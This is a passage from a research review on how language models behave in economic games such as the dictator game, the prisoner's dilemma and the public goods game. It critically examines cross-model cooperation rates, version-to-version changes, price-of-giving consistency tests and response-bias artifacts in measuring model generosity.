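Researchers can give a model a memory by including its earlier answers in the prompt, but the answers then stop being independent. Foster told six models to choose between two letters with equal probability, ten times in a row, and showed them their previous choices. Five of the models switched letters from one choice to the next 80% to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained each letter exactly five times, whereas independent choices would produce about 12 such sequences. A model that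 plays ten dictator games in one conversation might similarly give less because it gave a lot before.

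## Comparing many language models across games and versions

Language models differ widely in how often they cooperate, but it isn't clear whether a model that is more generous than others in one game is also more generous in another. The closest match to the human studies of this question is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested 25 models from seven companies in 38 games.

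### Cooperation, trust and bargaining in 25 models

Ten of the 38 are cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and the diner's dilemma. In the diner's dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally, which tempts everyone to order the expensive dish. Most of the cooperation games lasted ten rounds. Before each round, the model saw all earlier moves and the total number of rounds. The options had neutral labels such as J and F.

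Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's largest. The models differed much less in games where the players only have to coordinate, with success rates between 62% and 85%.

Affonso reports a similar pattern for trust. An index of trusting behaviour, from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. But the paper doesn't give a correlation between cooperation and trust across models, and it prints separate trust scores for only five of them. It also doesn't report how much each model gave in the dictator game, although that game was among the 38. With the printed figures, we can at best compare averages for each company.

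| Company | Models | Average cooperation | Average trust index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 60% | 0.57 |
| Alibaba | 1 | 49% | 0.45 |
| Mistral | 1 | 38% | 0.50 |
| Google | 6 | 35% | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 34% | 0.41 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 30% | 0.40 |
| Meta | 1 | 20% | 0.59 |

The two averages correlate at about 0.1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to 0.8. Without Meta, whose only model cooperated little but trusted a lot, the correlation is about 0.8. So these figures are compatible with almost anything. (The cooperation averages in the table come from the paper's list of individual models. Its own averages for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are a few points lower and don't match that list, but they lead to nearly the same correlations.)

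A single model can dominate other results in the same way. In the payoff-scaling experiment by Han and colleagues, the average cooperation of five models changed significantly, but the effect disappeared when they left out Grok 4.20.

Affonso also concludes that cooperation is unrelated to how hard a model bargains. In the bargaining games, models playing one another demanded 32% to 51% of the total on average, whatever their cooperation rate. However, only 16 of the models played one another, and none of those cooperated more than 57% of the time, so their demands can't show how the most cooperative models bargain. The paper also reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% in one bargaining game, and it describes OpenAI's newest models as demanding more, which suggests that cooperative models bargain less hard.

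A principal component analysis, which combines measures to capture as much of the difference between models as possible, doesn't settle the question either. The first component accounts for 25% of the variance and the second for 10%. But the measures include how varied a model's choices are and how much those choices change in the last round, so neither component is a score for generosity.

The 25 models also provide less information than 25 unrelated people would, because some of them behave very similarly. Anthropic's four larger models, for example, all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time. There is only limited evidence for Affonso's claim that the developer is the dominant predictor of cooperation. The company accounts for 40% of the variance in cooperation between models, but with so few models per company, randomly shuffled company names would account for 25% on average,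 and the difference is not statistically significant.

### How much depends on the opponent

A model's cooperation rate in a repeated game depends partly on how the other player behaves. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had three older models play 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted opponents. Average cooperation ranged only from 43% for GPT-4o to 57% for Claude 3.5, but the type of opponent made a far larger difference. The models cooperated in 74% of rounds with a generous opponent and much less with one that cooperated just often enough to exploit them. (The paper gives 33% for the exploitative opponents, but that is also its figure for opponents with a bad reputation, and its other averages imply something nearer 25%.)

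This matters for Affonso's comparison because the models didn't all face the same opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another, themselves and a set of fixed strategies, with five trials per pairing. The other nine, mostly larger and more expensive, played only the fixed strategies, once each. The fixed strategies include always cooperating, always defecting and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move.

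Anthropic's models show how much this could matter, since the four larger ones were in one design and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 was in the other. Haiku cooperated 39.8% of the time, about 30 points less than the larger models. Its opponents had cooperated in 50% of the preceding rounds, compared with 72% for Opus 4.6. After an opponent cooperated, Haiku cooperated 68.5% of the time, and after a defection 5.1%. If its opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's did, its rate after the first round would have been

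0.72 × 68.5% + 0.28 × 5.1% = 51%

instead of 37%. The rate for Opus was 68%, so the opponents account for nearly half of the 31-point gap. Some of that is Opus's own doing, though, because opponents that copy the previous move cooperate more with a player who cooperates.

The first round gives a cleaner comparison because models have no earlier moves to respond to. All four larger Anthropic models cooperated in the first round every time. The paper doesn't report Haiku's first-round rate, but the averages over all ten rounds and the last nine imply 10 × 39.8% − 9 × 36.9% = 66%. For models whose first-round rates it does report, this method comes within about a point. So the gap is at least as large when opponents can't have influenced it.

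Even the first-round comparison is imperfect. Affonso used 13 fixed strategies for the prisoner's dilemma but three for most other games. If every model played the full list, prisoner's dilemmas would make up about three quarters of the larger models' cooperation games and about half of the cheaper models'.

Another weakness is that the trial counts don't match. The two designs as described total nearly 58,000 trials, but the list of trials by model totals 51,906. The cheaper models' counts range from 1,529 to 4,532, although the design gives each of them the same number of pairings. The paper doesn't explain which trials are missing. The larger models' rates are less precise because they had only one trial per pairing, but this imprecision is too small to explain the gap between Opus and Haiku, whose confidence intervals are far apart.

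### From one version to the next

Affonso claims that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across OpenAI's small models while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's. But the OpenAI figures compare GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller and cheaper line. Size itself seems to affect cooperation, since *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post about a tournament of more than 100 models, reports that smaller models consistently defected more than larger ones in the same series. The table below therefore compares each model only with others in the same line. Eight of the 17 first-round rates were calculated in the same way as Haiku's, and the other nine are printed in the paper.

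| Product line | Versions, oldest first | Cooperation over ten rounds | Cooperation in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, standard size | 4.1, 5.3, 5.4 | 53.7%, 23.0%, 48.4% | 90%, 60%, 87% |
| GPT Mini | 4o, 4.1, 5 | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% | 90%, 68%, 16% |
| GPT Nano | 4.1, 5 | 15.1%, 1.5% | 14%, 2% |
| Gemini Flash | 2.0, 2.5, 3 | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% | 13%, 33%, 100% |
| Gemini Pro | 3, 3.1 | 56.2%, 35.7% | 87%, 63% |
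| Claude Sonnet | 4.5, 4.6 | 69.0%, 70.9% | 100%, 100% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.6 | 70.4%, 71.5% | 100%, 100% |

The changes are just as clear in the first round, before opponents' moves can influence a model's choices. But they don't follow a steady trend within each company. Cooperation fell and then mostly recovered in OpenAI's standard-size models. It rose steeply in Google's Flash models but fell by 20 points between two consecutive versions of Google's Pro line.

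Affonso also exaggerates the change a customer would notice. If a company replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, the defection rate would rise from about 50% to 94%. This is less than double, but the paper claims a 33-fold increase.

The table allows a rough version of the human retest studies, if successive versions of a model are treated as the same individual. Pairing each version with the next one in its line gives ten pairs. Average cooperation hardly changed, from 41% in the older versions to 38% in the newer ones, but the typical change from one version to the next was 19 points, up or down. The correlation between older and newer versions is 0.54, similar to the 0.45 for Americans who played the dictator game again after two or four years. Without the two Claude pairs, it is only 0.10, so for the other companies' products, one version's cooperation would have barely helped predict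 the next version's. Both correlations for the models are imprecise because there are only ten pairs, and several share a model or a company.

Expectations in the trust game also seem to have changed between versions of OpenAI's models. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, showed 20 models five examples of how much receivers had returned and asked them to predict the share that the next receiver would return. They used each prediction to generate five new examples, and repeated this 30 times. The starting examples gradually lose their influence, so the predictions settle on whatever the model expects without evidence. GPT-4.1's expectations were the closest to the share that people return, about 37%, while GPT-5.2's were lower. These are beliefs about other players, so they don't show that GPT-5.2 itself would give less.

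A company can also change a model without changing its name. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) ran trust games on the public websites of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. The companies didn't disclose the models' settings. If a company had updated its model halfway through, the change would have looked like random variation between answers. *Corrupted by Reasoning* warns that updates to commercial models may prevent others from exactly reproducing its results. None of these studies repeated its games months later under the same model name, so they can't show how often such changes affect giving. They also don't include models released in autumn 2026.

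### Why a model gives in one game and not in another

Even a single version of a model can look generous in one game and selfish in another. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang and colleagues asked four models for 100 decisions in each of several games and compared them with people's decisions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, gave more than people did in the dictator game and offered more in the ultimatum game, but contributed less in the public goods game. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than people in both the dictator and public goods games. It contributed exactly half of its endowment every time, but it also opened exactly half of the boxes in a game about risk, so choosing half may have little to do with generosity.

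Qwen's pattern would fit a player who likes to share but expects other group members to free-ride. It could equally come from a weak model that doesn't understand the public goods game. Four models are far too few to tell whether those that give the most as dictators also tend to contribute the most to the public good.

Models' choices differ most clearly between repeated and one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round and sampled each decision ten times. The eight recent models defected essentially every time, and only the older GPT-4o sometimes cooperated. In Affonso's ten-round games, two of those eight, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, cooperated in about 100% and 66% of first rounds, respectively.

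The drop in cooperation from about 100% to almost zero suggests that Gemini 3 Flash cooperates for the sake of later rounds. Cooperating in the first of ten rounds can pay off because the other player may cooperate in return, while in a single round it only costs money. The prompts also differed between the two studies, so wording may explain part of the drop. People respond much less sharply to whether there are later rounds. According to a meta-analysis that Affonso cites, they still cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot games.

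Kundu and colleagues then gave the models a reason to cooperate in a single round by telling them how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at higher levels. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but not at all at the highest levels.

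A selfish player could have good reason to switch to cooperating. In the example near the start, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. Suppose a player believes that the other will make the same choice with probability p and will otherwise defect. The player then expects 5p + (1 − p) from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so cooperating is better when p is above 0.50. If the player believes that the other will otherwise do the opposite, the expected payoff from defecting is 3p + 7(1 − p), and the threshold rises to 0.75. This reasoning is controversial because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, and GPT-5.4 mini tended to reject it for that reason.

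The models' written reasoning also fits a selfish motive. Another model classified it and found concern for the player's own payoff throughout, but hardly any for joint welfare. Written reasoning doesn't always reveal what produced an answer, but here it agrees with the choices. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, also found that cooperation depended on whether the other player was likely to make the same choice. Models cooperated as much with a stranger who was likely to do so as with a copy of themselves.

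Older models often cooperate for less strategic reasons. De Melo and colleagues tested this with the harmony game, where cooperating earns a player more whatever the other player does, so even a completely selfish player who understands the payoffs should always cooperate. The newer models they tested (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) nearly always did, but the older ones did so less reliably. Some of the older models' cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore come from a poor understanding of the payoffs.

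*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) found something similar in five small, older models. People cooperated in 56.1% of rounds when they kept the same partner but only 28.5% when partners changed. Qwen2.5-7B cooperated in all 100 rounds either way, despite being instructed to maximize its own points. Two other models cooperated more with changing partners. The changing partners had no memory of earlier rounds, so the comparison with people isn't exact.

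Some older models did respond to incentives, though. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play a public goods game in groups of three, where contributing meant paying 10 into the pot. With a multiplier of 1.1, a contributor got back 3.67 of their own 10, losing 6.33. With a multiplier of 2.9, they lost only 0.33. The models contributed more when they lost less by doing so, and moved towards defection near the end. A generous player might do the same, since giving loses them less and does more good when the multiplier is high, but a player who ignores the payoffs would not.

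*Corrupted by Reasoning* comes close to concluding that reasoning makes models selfish, based on a public goods game between seven copies of the same model. In each of 15 rounds, each copy had 20 tokens it could contribute and could join either a group whose members could punish or reward one another or a group without sanctions.

| Model | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 tokens or less | Runs |
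|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% | 1 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 5 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 5 |

The models that reason before answering contributed less on average, but all of them came from OpenAI, and only o1-mini and o1-preview free-rode most of the time. The average contribution of o3-mini rose with reasoning effort, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run. Affonso's data offer a better test because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played with and without reasoning. Reasoning lowered their cooperation rates only slightly, from 39.8% to 39.3% for Claude and from 28.5% to 26.5% for Gemini.

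Llama's high contributions are also doubtful evidence of generosity. It cooperated only 19.9% of the time in Affonso's games, ranking 21st out of 25, and cooperated more often after an opponent defected than after one cooperated. In the public goods game, it almost always joined the group with sanctions, where contributing can earn rewards and avoid punishment, while o1-mini usually joined the other group. One of Llama's printed explanations includes increasing its own payoff as a reason for contributing everything. But with all seven copies in one group, each token contributed returned only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the contributor. Unless rewards made up the difference, Llama had miscalculated, and contributing reduced its payoff.

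Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 are the best candidates for models that give without expecting anything in return. They still cooperated 56% to 59% of the time in the last of Affonso's ten rounds, when nobody could reward or punish a player any more. In the standard version of the game, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points instead of 3. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth.

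Affonso suggests that these models may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may not be inclined to work out that they can defect in the last round without retaliation. Opus 4.6 played something close to tit-for-tat throughout and may simply have continued doing so in the last round. Sonnet 4.5 cooperated just as often overall, but its cooperation rate fell from 61% to 32% in the last round. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma would help separate the two explanations, since it has no earlier pattern to continue, but Kundu and colleagues tested only Haiku among Anthropic's models, and Haiku defected.

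## Telling a preference from a habit of answering

A language model that gives away $50 out of $100 may favour equal payoffs, or it may just tend to answer 50. We can't tell which from the plain dictator game, because 50 is the fair split, the midpoint of the range and a common round number. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a typical prompt, in which the model must reply with only a whole number, the dollars it gives to another player. The same doubt applies to the even splits that Einwiller and colleagues found.

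### Changing the price of giving

Researchers can tell a preference from a habit of answering by changing what a gift is worth. Suppose a player divides 100 tokens, each worth 1 point to the player if kept and 4 points to the other player if passed on. Passing 20 tokens gives each player 80 points, and passing all 100 gives the largest combined total, 400 points. If a passed token is worth only a quarter of a point, the player must pass 80 tokens to equalize the payoffs and none to maximize the total.

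| What the player does | Tokens passed if each is worth 4 | If each is worth 1 | If each is worth 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes own payoff | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equalizes payoffs | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Maximizes the total | 100 | any number | 0 |
| Always answers 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A player who always answers 50 ends up with 50 points while the other player gets 200 in the first case and 12.5 in the last, so neither split is equal or efficient.

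Economists define the price of giving as the number of points a player gives up for each point the other receives. It is 0.25 in the first case and 4 in the last. When the price falls, a player who equalizes payoffs passes fewer tokens and a player who maximizes the total passes more. In a mixed group, these reactions can cancel out, so researchers have to look at each player separately.

### Do the choices fit any preference at all?

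Most players don't follow one of these rules exactly. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) tests whether a player's choices at many prices fit any single set of preferences. If a player chose outcome A when B was within the budget, the player must like A at least as much as B. If B would have left part of the budget unused, the player must like A strictly more, assuming that extra points for either player are an improvement. Choices violate GARP if they imply, directly or through a chain of other choices, that the player likes A at least as much as B but also likes B strictly more than A.

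Two decisions are enough to show a contradiction in a player's choices. Suppose a player has 60 tokens in each decision and can keep them or pass them to another player. In the first decision, a token is worth 2 points if kept and 1 if passed. In the second, it is worth 1 if kept and 2 if passed. The player passes 50 tokens in the first decision, so the player gets 20 points and the other gets 50. In the second, the player passes 10 tokens, so the player gets 50 points and the other gets 20.

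In the first decision, the player chose a 20/50 split (20 points for itself and 50 for the other player) but could have passed 20 tokens for an 80/20 split. Since 80/20 is better than 50/20, the player must prefer 20/50 to 50/20. In the second decision, the player chose 50/20 but could have passed 25 tokens for 35/50. Since 35/50 is better than 20/50, the player must also prefer 50/20 to 20/50, so no set of preferences fits both decisions.

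A consistent player may pass more tokens when they must give up more points for each point the other player gets. For example, a player who equalizes payoffs would pass 40 tokens in the first decision and 20 in the second, leaving both players with 40 points each time.

The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious the violations are. It is roughly the fraction to which we would have to shrink the player's budgets to remove every contradiction. In the first decision, each point for the other player uses 2 points of the 120-point budget, so the outcome of 50 and 20 would have used 50 + 2 × 20 = 90. The second decision is the mirror image, so the index is 90/120 = 0.75. A player without violations scores 1.

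According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some concave utility function could have produced it. A habit can also satisfy GARP. A player who passes half of the tokens at every price makes the same choices as one who maximizes the product of the two payoffs. If the player passes x of 100 tokens and each passed token is worth v points, the product is (100 − x) × vx, which is largest at x = 50 whatever v is. The player in the table who always answers 50 would therefore score a perfect 1.

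Two further changes can expose such a habit. With 80 tokens instead of 100, a player who halves passes 40, while a player attached to the number still passes 50. And if the other player already has 100 points and every token is worth 1 point to either player, the product of their final holdings is (100 − x) × (100 + x), which is largest when the player passes nothing. A player who halves out of habit still passes 50. (So does someone who cares about the product but ignores what the other player already has.)

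### How people respond to the price

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) gave 176 economics students eight or eleven such decisions. In each one, the student split 40 to 100 tokens with someone else, and each token was worth 1 to 4 points depending on who got it. A point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters paid out one decision chosen at random.

Only 18 students violated GARP, and 3 of those had an index below 0.95, the researchers' threshold for a serious violation. The test was reasonably strict, since simulated players who chose at random violated GARP 78% of the time with eight decisions and 95% with eleven.

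The students also gave more when they had to give up less for each point the other person received. Those who made eleven decisions passed 8.5% of their tokens on average when they gave up 4 points for each point received, and 37% when they gave up a quarter of a point. Many followed one of the rules in the table in every decision: 40 kept everything, 25 equalized payoffs and 11 maximized the total. Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone else to the nearest rule, which put 47% of all students closest to keeping everything, 30% to equalizing payoffs and 22% to maximizing the total.

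When tokens were worth the same to both players, as in a plain dictator game, 6 of the 11 students who maximized the total payoff kept everything. They would have looked completely selfish in that game alone, although they gave everything away whenever a token was worth more to the other player.

GARP's assumption that extra points are always an improvement doesn't hold for everyone. In one session, the experimenters fixed the division of the tokens and let the students choose how much each token was worth, from nothing to 10 cents. About 23% of the students sometimes chose a lower value, which reduced both players' earnings, apparently because they disliked the inequality.

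In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007) displayed the budgets as graphs, which let them collect many more decisions from each person. They also used budgets for three people, to separate how someone weighs their own payoff against others' from how they weigh two other people's payoffs against each other. In an earlier version of the paper, Kariv and Markovits (2005) concluded that standard demand theory explains people's giving very well, and that preferences range from maximizing the total payoff, through helping whoever has least, to complete selfishness.

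Most people's giving in dictator games follows a stable preference in the sense that GARP tests. But that preference doesn't always carry over to other games, as Blanco and colleagues found with their guilt measure.

### Language models at different prices

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) tested a GPT model in this way on choices about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Later studies tested other models the same way. The reinforcement learning survey concludes that language models can look rational in some narrow areas and fragile in others, and it warns against treating a good score as evidence that a model has a stable utility function.

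Wang and colleagues repeated the sharing task with four models from 2024 and early 2025. Each model divided 100 points between itself and another player at 25 prices, and completed the series 100 times.

| Player | Average efficiency index when sharing |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.999 |
| GPT-4o | 0.994 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.968 |
| People, in five earlier experiments | 0.860 to 0.967 |

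The models were at least as consistent as people, but this may be partly because each model could see its earlier decisions and keep applying the same rule. The two small models, Llama and Qwen, were less consistent when they had to make all 25 decisions in one reply, and when they had to pick from a list of 21 divisions instead of naming a number. Making all the decisions at once did not affect the consistency of GPT-4o or DeepSeek.

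A score near 1 also doesn't rule out a habit of choosing half. DeepSeek chose exactly half in two of the same team's other games. If it did so here too, its score would be nearly perfect even though the price had no effect on its choices.

In *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, Dodivers and Rafai (2025) looked for this habit directly. An earlier study found that ChatGPT-3.5 tends to give away half of its money in the plain dictator game, and interpreted this as fairness. Dodivers and Rafai repeated the experiment but multiplied the donations by different factors. They concluded that ChatGPT-3.5 gives half because half is a focal point, an answer that stands out from the others, rather than out of fairness. ChatGPT-4o's choices fitted altruism better than a dislike of inequality.

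By contrast, Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found that most of the models they tested favoured equal splits in dictator-style games, and their estimates of the models' inequality aversion are higher than those usually found for people. The estimates use the Fehr–Schmidt model, as Blanco and colleagues did. Under it, any player who splits the money evenly in a plain dictator game gets a guilt parameter of at least 0.5, even one who always answers with the midpoint. How far such an estimate reflects fairness therefore depends on whether the games include some where the equal split is not the midpoint. Cook and colleagues also found that changes in the prompt, such as hiding the social context, reliably altered the models' choices.

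Another way to avoid the number 50 is to offer only two options. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) used six such dictator games from a 2002 study of people. In one, the dictator chose between 400 for each player and an unequal split with a larger total, and 52% of people chose the equal split. Four models played each game 100 times.

Without further instructions, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to choose the option with the larger total payoff, while Llama-3-70B was more selfish. Each model was fairly consistent. Their choices were quite different from people's, so they were evidently not just repeating the human results, which are almost certainly in the training data.

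A model choosing between two options may still answer from habit, by favouring one side. When Horton and colleagues told GPT-4o to care only about the total, it chose the right-hand option in five of the six games. A model that always chose the right-hand option would have made the same choices in those five games. Playing each game with the options in both orders would distinguish a preference for the total from a habit of choosing one side.

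The models did take the payoffs into account when the prompt told them what to value. When told to care only about fairness, the total payoff or their own payoff, they nearly always chose accordingly. The main exceptions were DeepSeek and Llama, which rejected an equal option with a smaller total when told to care only about fairness.

Horton and colleagues then looked for the mix of these three instructions that best matched the human choices. Depending on the model, it contained 51% to 56% selfish players, 37% to 49% who maximized the total and at most 10% who wanted equality. In a set of two-stage games, these mixes predicted people's choices with about half the mean squared error of the models without instructions. A model without instructions behaves more like one type of person than like a human population.

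### When the preference stops at the next game

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether a preference measured in allocation tasks carries over to other games. Three recent models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, completed 15 sets of allocation choices, including decisions at different prices of giving. They also played three games with a partner: a public goods game, a game in which players risked losing money if their combined contributions were too low, and a game in which players could exhaust a shared resource.

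The researchers estimated how much each model valued different outcomes. The part that concerns money is

(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff

where a is the altruism parameter. It is 0 for a player who ignores the partner's payoff and 0.5 for one who values both payoffs equally. Separate terms cover the gap between the players and effects on the environment. The statistical model also allows for mistakes, short-sighted planning and a tendency to repeat the previous move, so that it doesn't automatically count these as preferences.

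In the allocation tasks, all three models had an altruism parameter of about 0.5, meaning they valued a point for the partner about as much as a point for themselves. They gave almost no weight to the gap between the two players' points, like the models in Horton and colleagues' games that chose the larger total. But in all three games with a partner, the altruism parameter was close to zero. In the final rounds, the models earned more for themselves than their allocation choices predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where their partners earned little.

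Estimates from each of the three games helped to predict choices in the other two, so this wasn't peculiar to one game. Recent models also nearly always defected in the one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, which fits the low altruism.

The mismatch may arise because the partner in these games was a script, and the prompt disclosed the rule it followed. A model might treat such a partner as a mechanism rather than as someone who benefits from its generosity. The allocation estimate could also be misleading. A model that always chose the middle of the range would get an altruism parameter of about 0.5 too, because its choices would be halfway between selfishness and complete generosity. Abels and colleagues allow for random mistakes in the allocation tasks, but not for a pull towards the middle.

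The models could follow the payoffs when a prompt described what to value. When instructed to value only their own payoff, they had an average altruism parameter of 0.01 in the allocation tasks and 0.05 in the games. When instructed to value only the partner's, they averaged 0.96 and 0.93. So the models can be generous in the games, but don't seem to be by default.

### Separating a trait from a way of answering

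Psychologists have long dealt with a similar problem in questionnaires, where some people tend to agree with whatever they read. They usually address it by including reversed items. A person who worries a lot should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", while someone who agrees with everything will agree with both.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this to 56 models, 46 with downloadable weights and 10 proprietary. They describe each answer as

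answer = m + k × (trait − m) + bias + error

where m is the midpoint of the scale, and k is 1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reversed one. The bias is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item says. If F is the average answer to the ordinary items and R the average answer to the reversed ones, then apart from error

F = trait + bias

R = 2m − trait + bias

Subtracting R from F removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

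trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model answers on a scale from 1 to 5 and averages 4.4 on the ordinary items of an agreeableness scale and 3.8 on the reversed ones. Its trait score is 3 + 0.3 = 3.3, close to the midpoint, and its bias is 4.1 − 3 = 1.1. With only ordinary items, it would have scored 4.4 and looked very agreeable.

The same averages show why respondents differ from one another. Across respondents, the correlation between F and R is negative if they differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. The share of the differences that comes from bias is (1 + correlation)/2. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models, so bias accounts for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of those between models. Across all five personality traits, bias accounts for 9% to 16% of the differences between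 people and 81% to 90% of those between models.

Five of the models answered every item with the same number. Without them, the range for models is still 78% to 87%. Size made little difference among the models with downloadable weights, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The proprietary models were less biased, and on agreeableness, the trait closest to generosity, their bias was about the same as a typical person's. The high percentages therefore describe the whole collection of models better than they describe the leading products.

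Models could also have traits even if bias accounts for a large share of the differences between their answers. If all 56 models were equally agreeable, the trait would account for none of those differences. However, the models' trait scores were close to the midpoint, which is also where a model that ignored the content of the items would score. Meyer and colleagues found that the biases were stable within a model, especially within the same kind of test. So a model's answers can reflect something lasting about the model without reflecting the trait the questionnaire is meant to measure.

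Bias can make a poor measure look reliable. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, the models' answers to different items agreed strongly when nearly all items were scored in the same direction, with reliabilities between 0.85 and 0.96. When about half were reverse-scored, the agreement almost disappeared. The correlation between the share of reverse-scored items and the agreement was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

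Behavioural tasks had the same problem. In a choice between lotteries, a model that favours option B looks adventurous when B is the risky lottery and cautious when B is the safe one. The gap between profiles based on ordinary items and those based on reversed items was even larger in the risk measures than in the personality questionnaires.

None of these measures involved giving, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how much of the difference in models' generosity is bias. But the games are open to the same error, because in most of them a higher number counts as more generous. The dictator, the ultimatum proposer, the trust-game sender and receiver, and the contributor to a public good all name an amount to hand over. A model that tends to name high numbers would look generous in all of these roles.

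A group of models that differed only in this tendency could therefore seem to have a cooperative phenotype. Suppose the models don't differ in generosity, the tendency has a variance of 4 between models, and everything else adds 1. Giving in any two games would then correlate at 4/5 = 0.80, twice the typical correlation among people.

### A giving task with a reversed question

A researcher can reverse a dictator game by asking "How much do you keep?" instead of "How much do you give?" With $100 to divide, the midpoint is 50. If G is the answer to the giving question and K the answer to the keeping question, Meyer and colleagues' equations become

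gift = 50 + (G − K)/2

bias = (G + K)/2 − 50

Here are four invented models, with their average answers in dollars.

| Model | "How much do you give?" | "How much do you keep?" | Estimated gift | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 70 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 50 | +20 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

C answers 70 to both questions. Its estimated gift of 50 isn't evidence of fairness, because any model that gives the same answer to both questions gets 50. The usual question on its own would make B and C look equally generous.

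Model D shows the limit of reversing the question. A habit of answering 50 produces no measurable bias, because a model that gives $50 out of $100 also keeps $50. To detect this habit, the researcher also has to change the price of giving. If each dollar passed is worth $4 to the recipient, a model that equalizes payoffs gives $20 and keeps $80, while one that always answers 50 still gives $50. A good test therefore reverses the question to detect a habit of choosing high or low numbers, and changes the price to detect a habit of choosing the middle.

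The word "keep" may also do more than reverse the scale. Suppose a model gives $30 when asked how much to give, but keeps $80 instead of $70 when asked how much to keep, because that wording implies a stronger claim to the money. The equations then produce a gift of $25 and a bias of +5, although the model has no preference for high numbers. A researcher can check for this by leaving the question unchanged and reversing the order of the answers, for example by listing the possible gifts from $0 to $100 in half of the runs and from $100 to $0 in the other half. Meyer and colleagues suggest a similar method for questionnaires, reversing the answer scale for half of the items, but they haven't tested it.

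In games with two options, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the equivalent test is to swap the options' labels and order. Foster's results for matching pennies suggest that labels and order matter most when a model is nearly indifferent between the options.

### Whether models act as they describe themselves

Asking a model how generous it is may not get around the distortions in giving tasks, because models' descriptions of themselves have been poor guides to their behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires about personality and self-control, then tested their risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving up their own answer to agree with the user). Only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people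 would predict, close to the 50% expected by chance.

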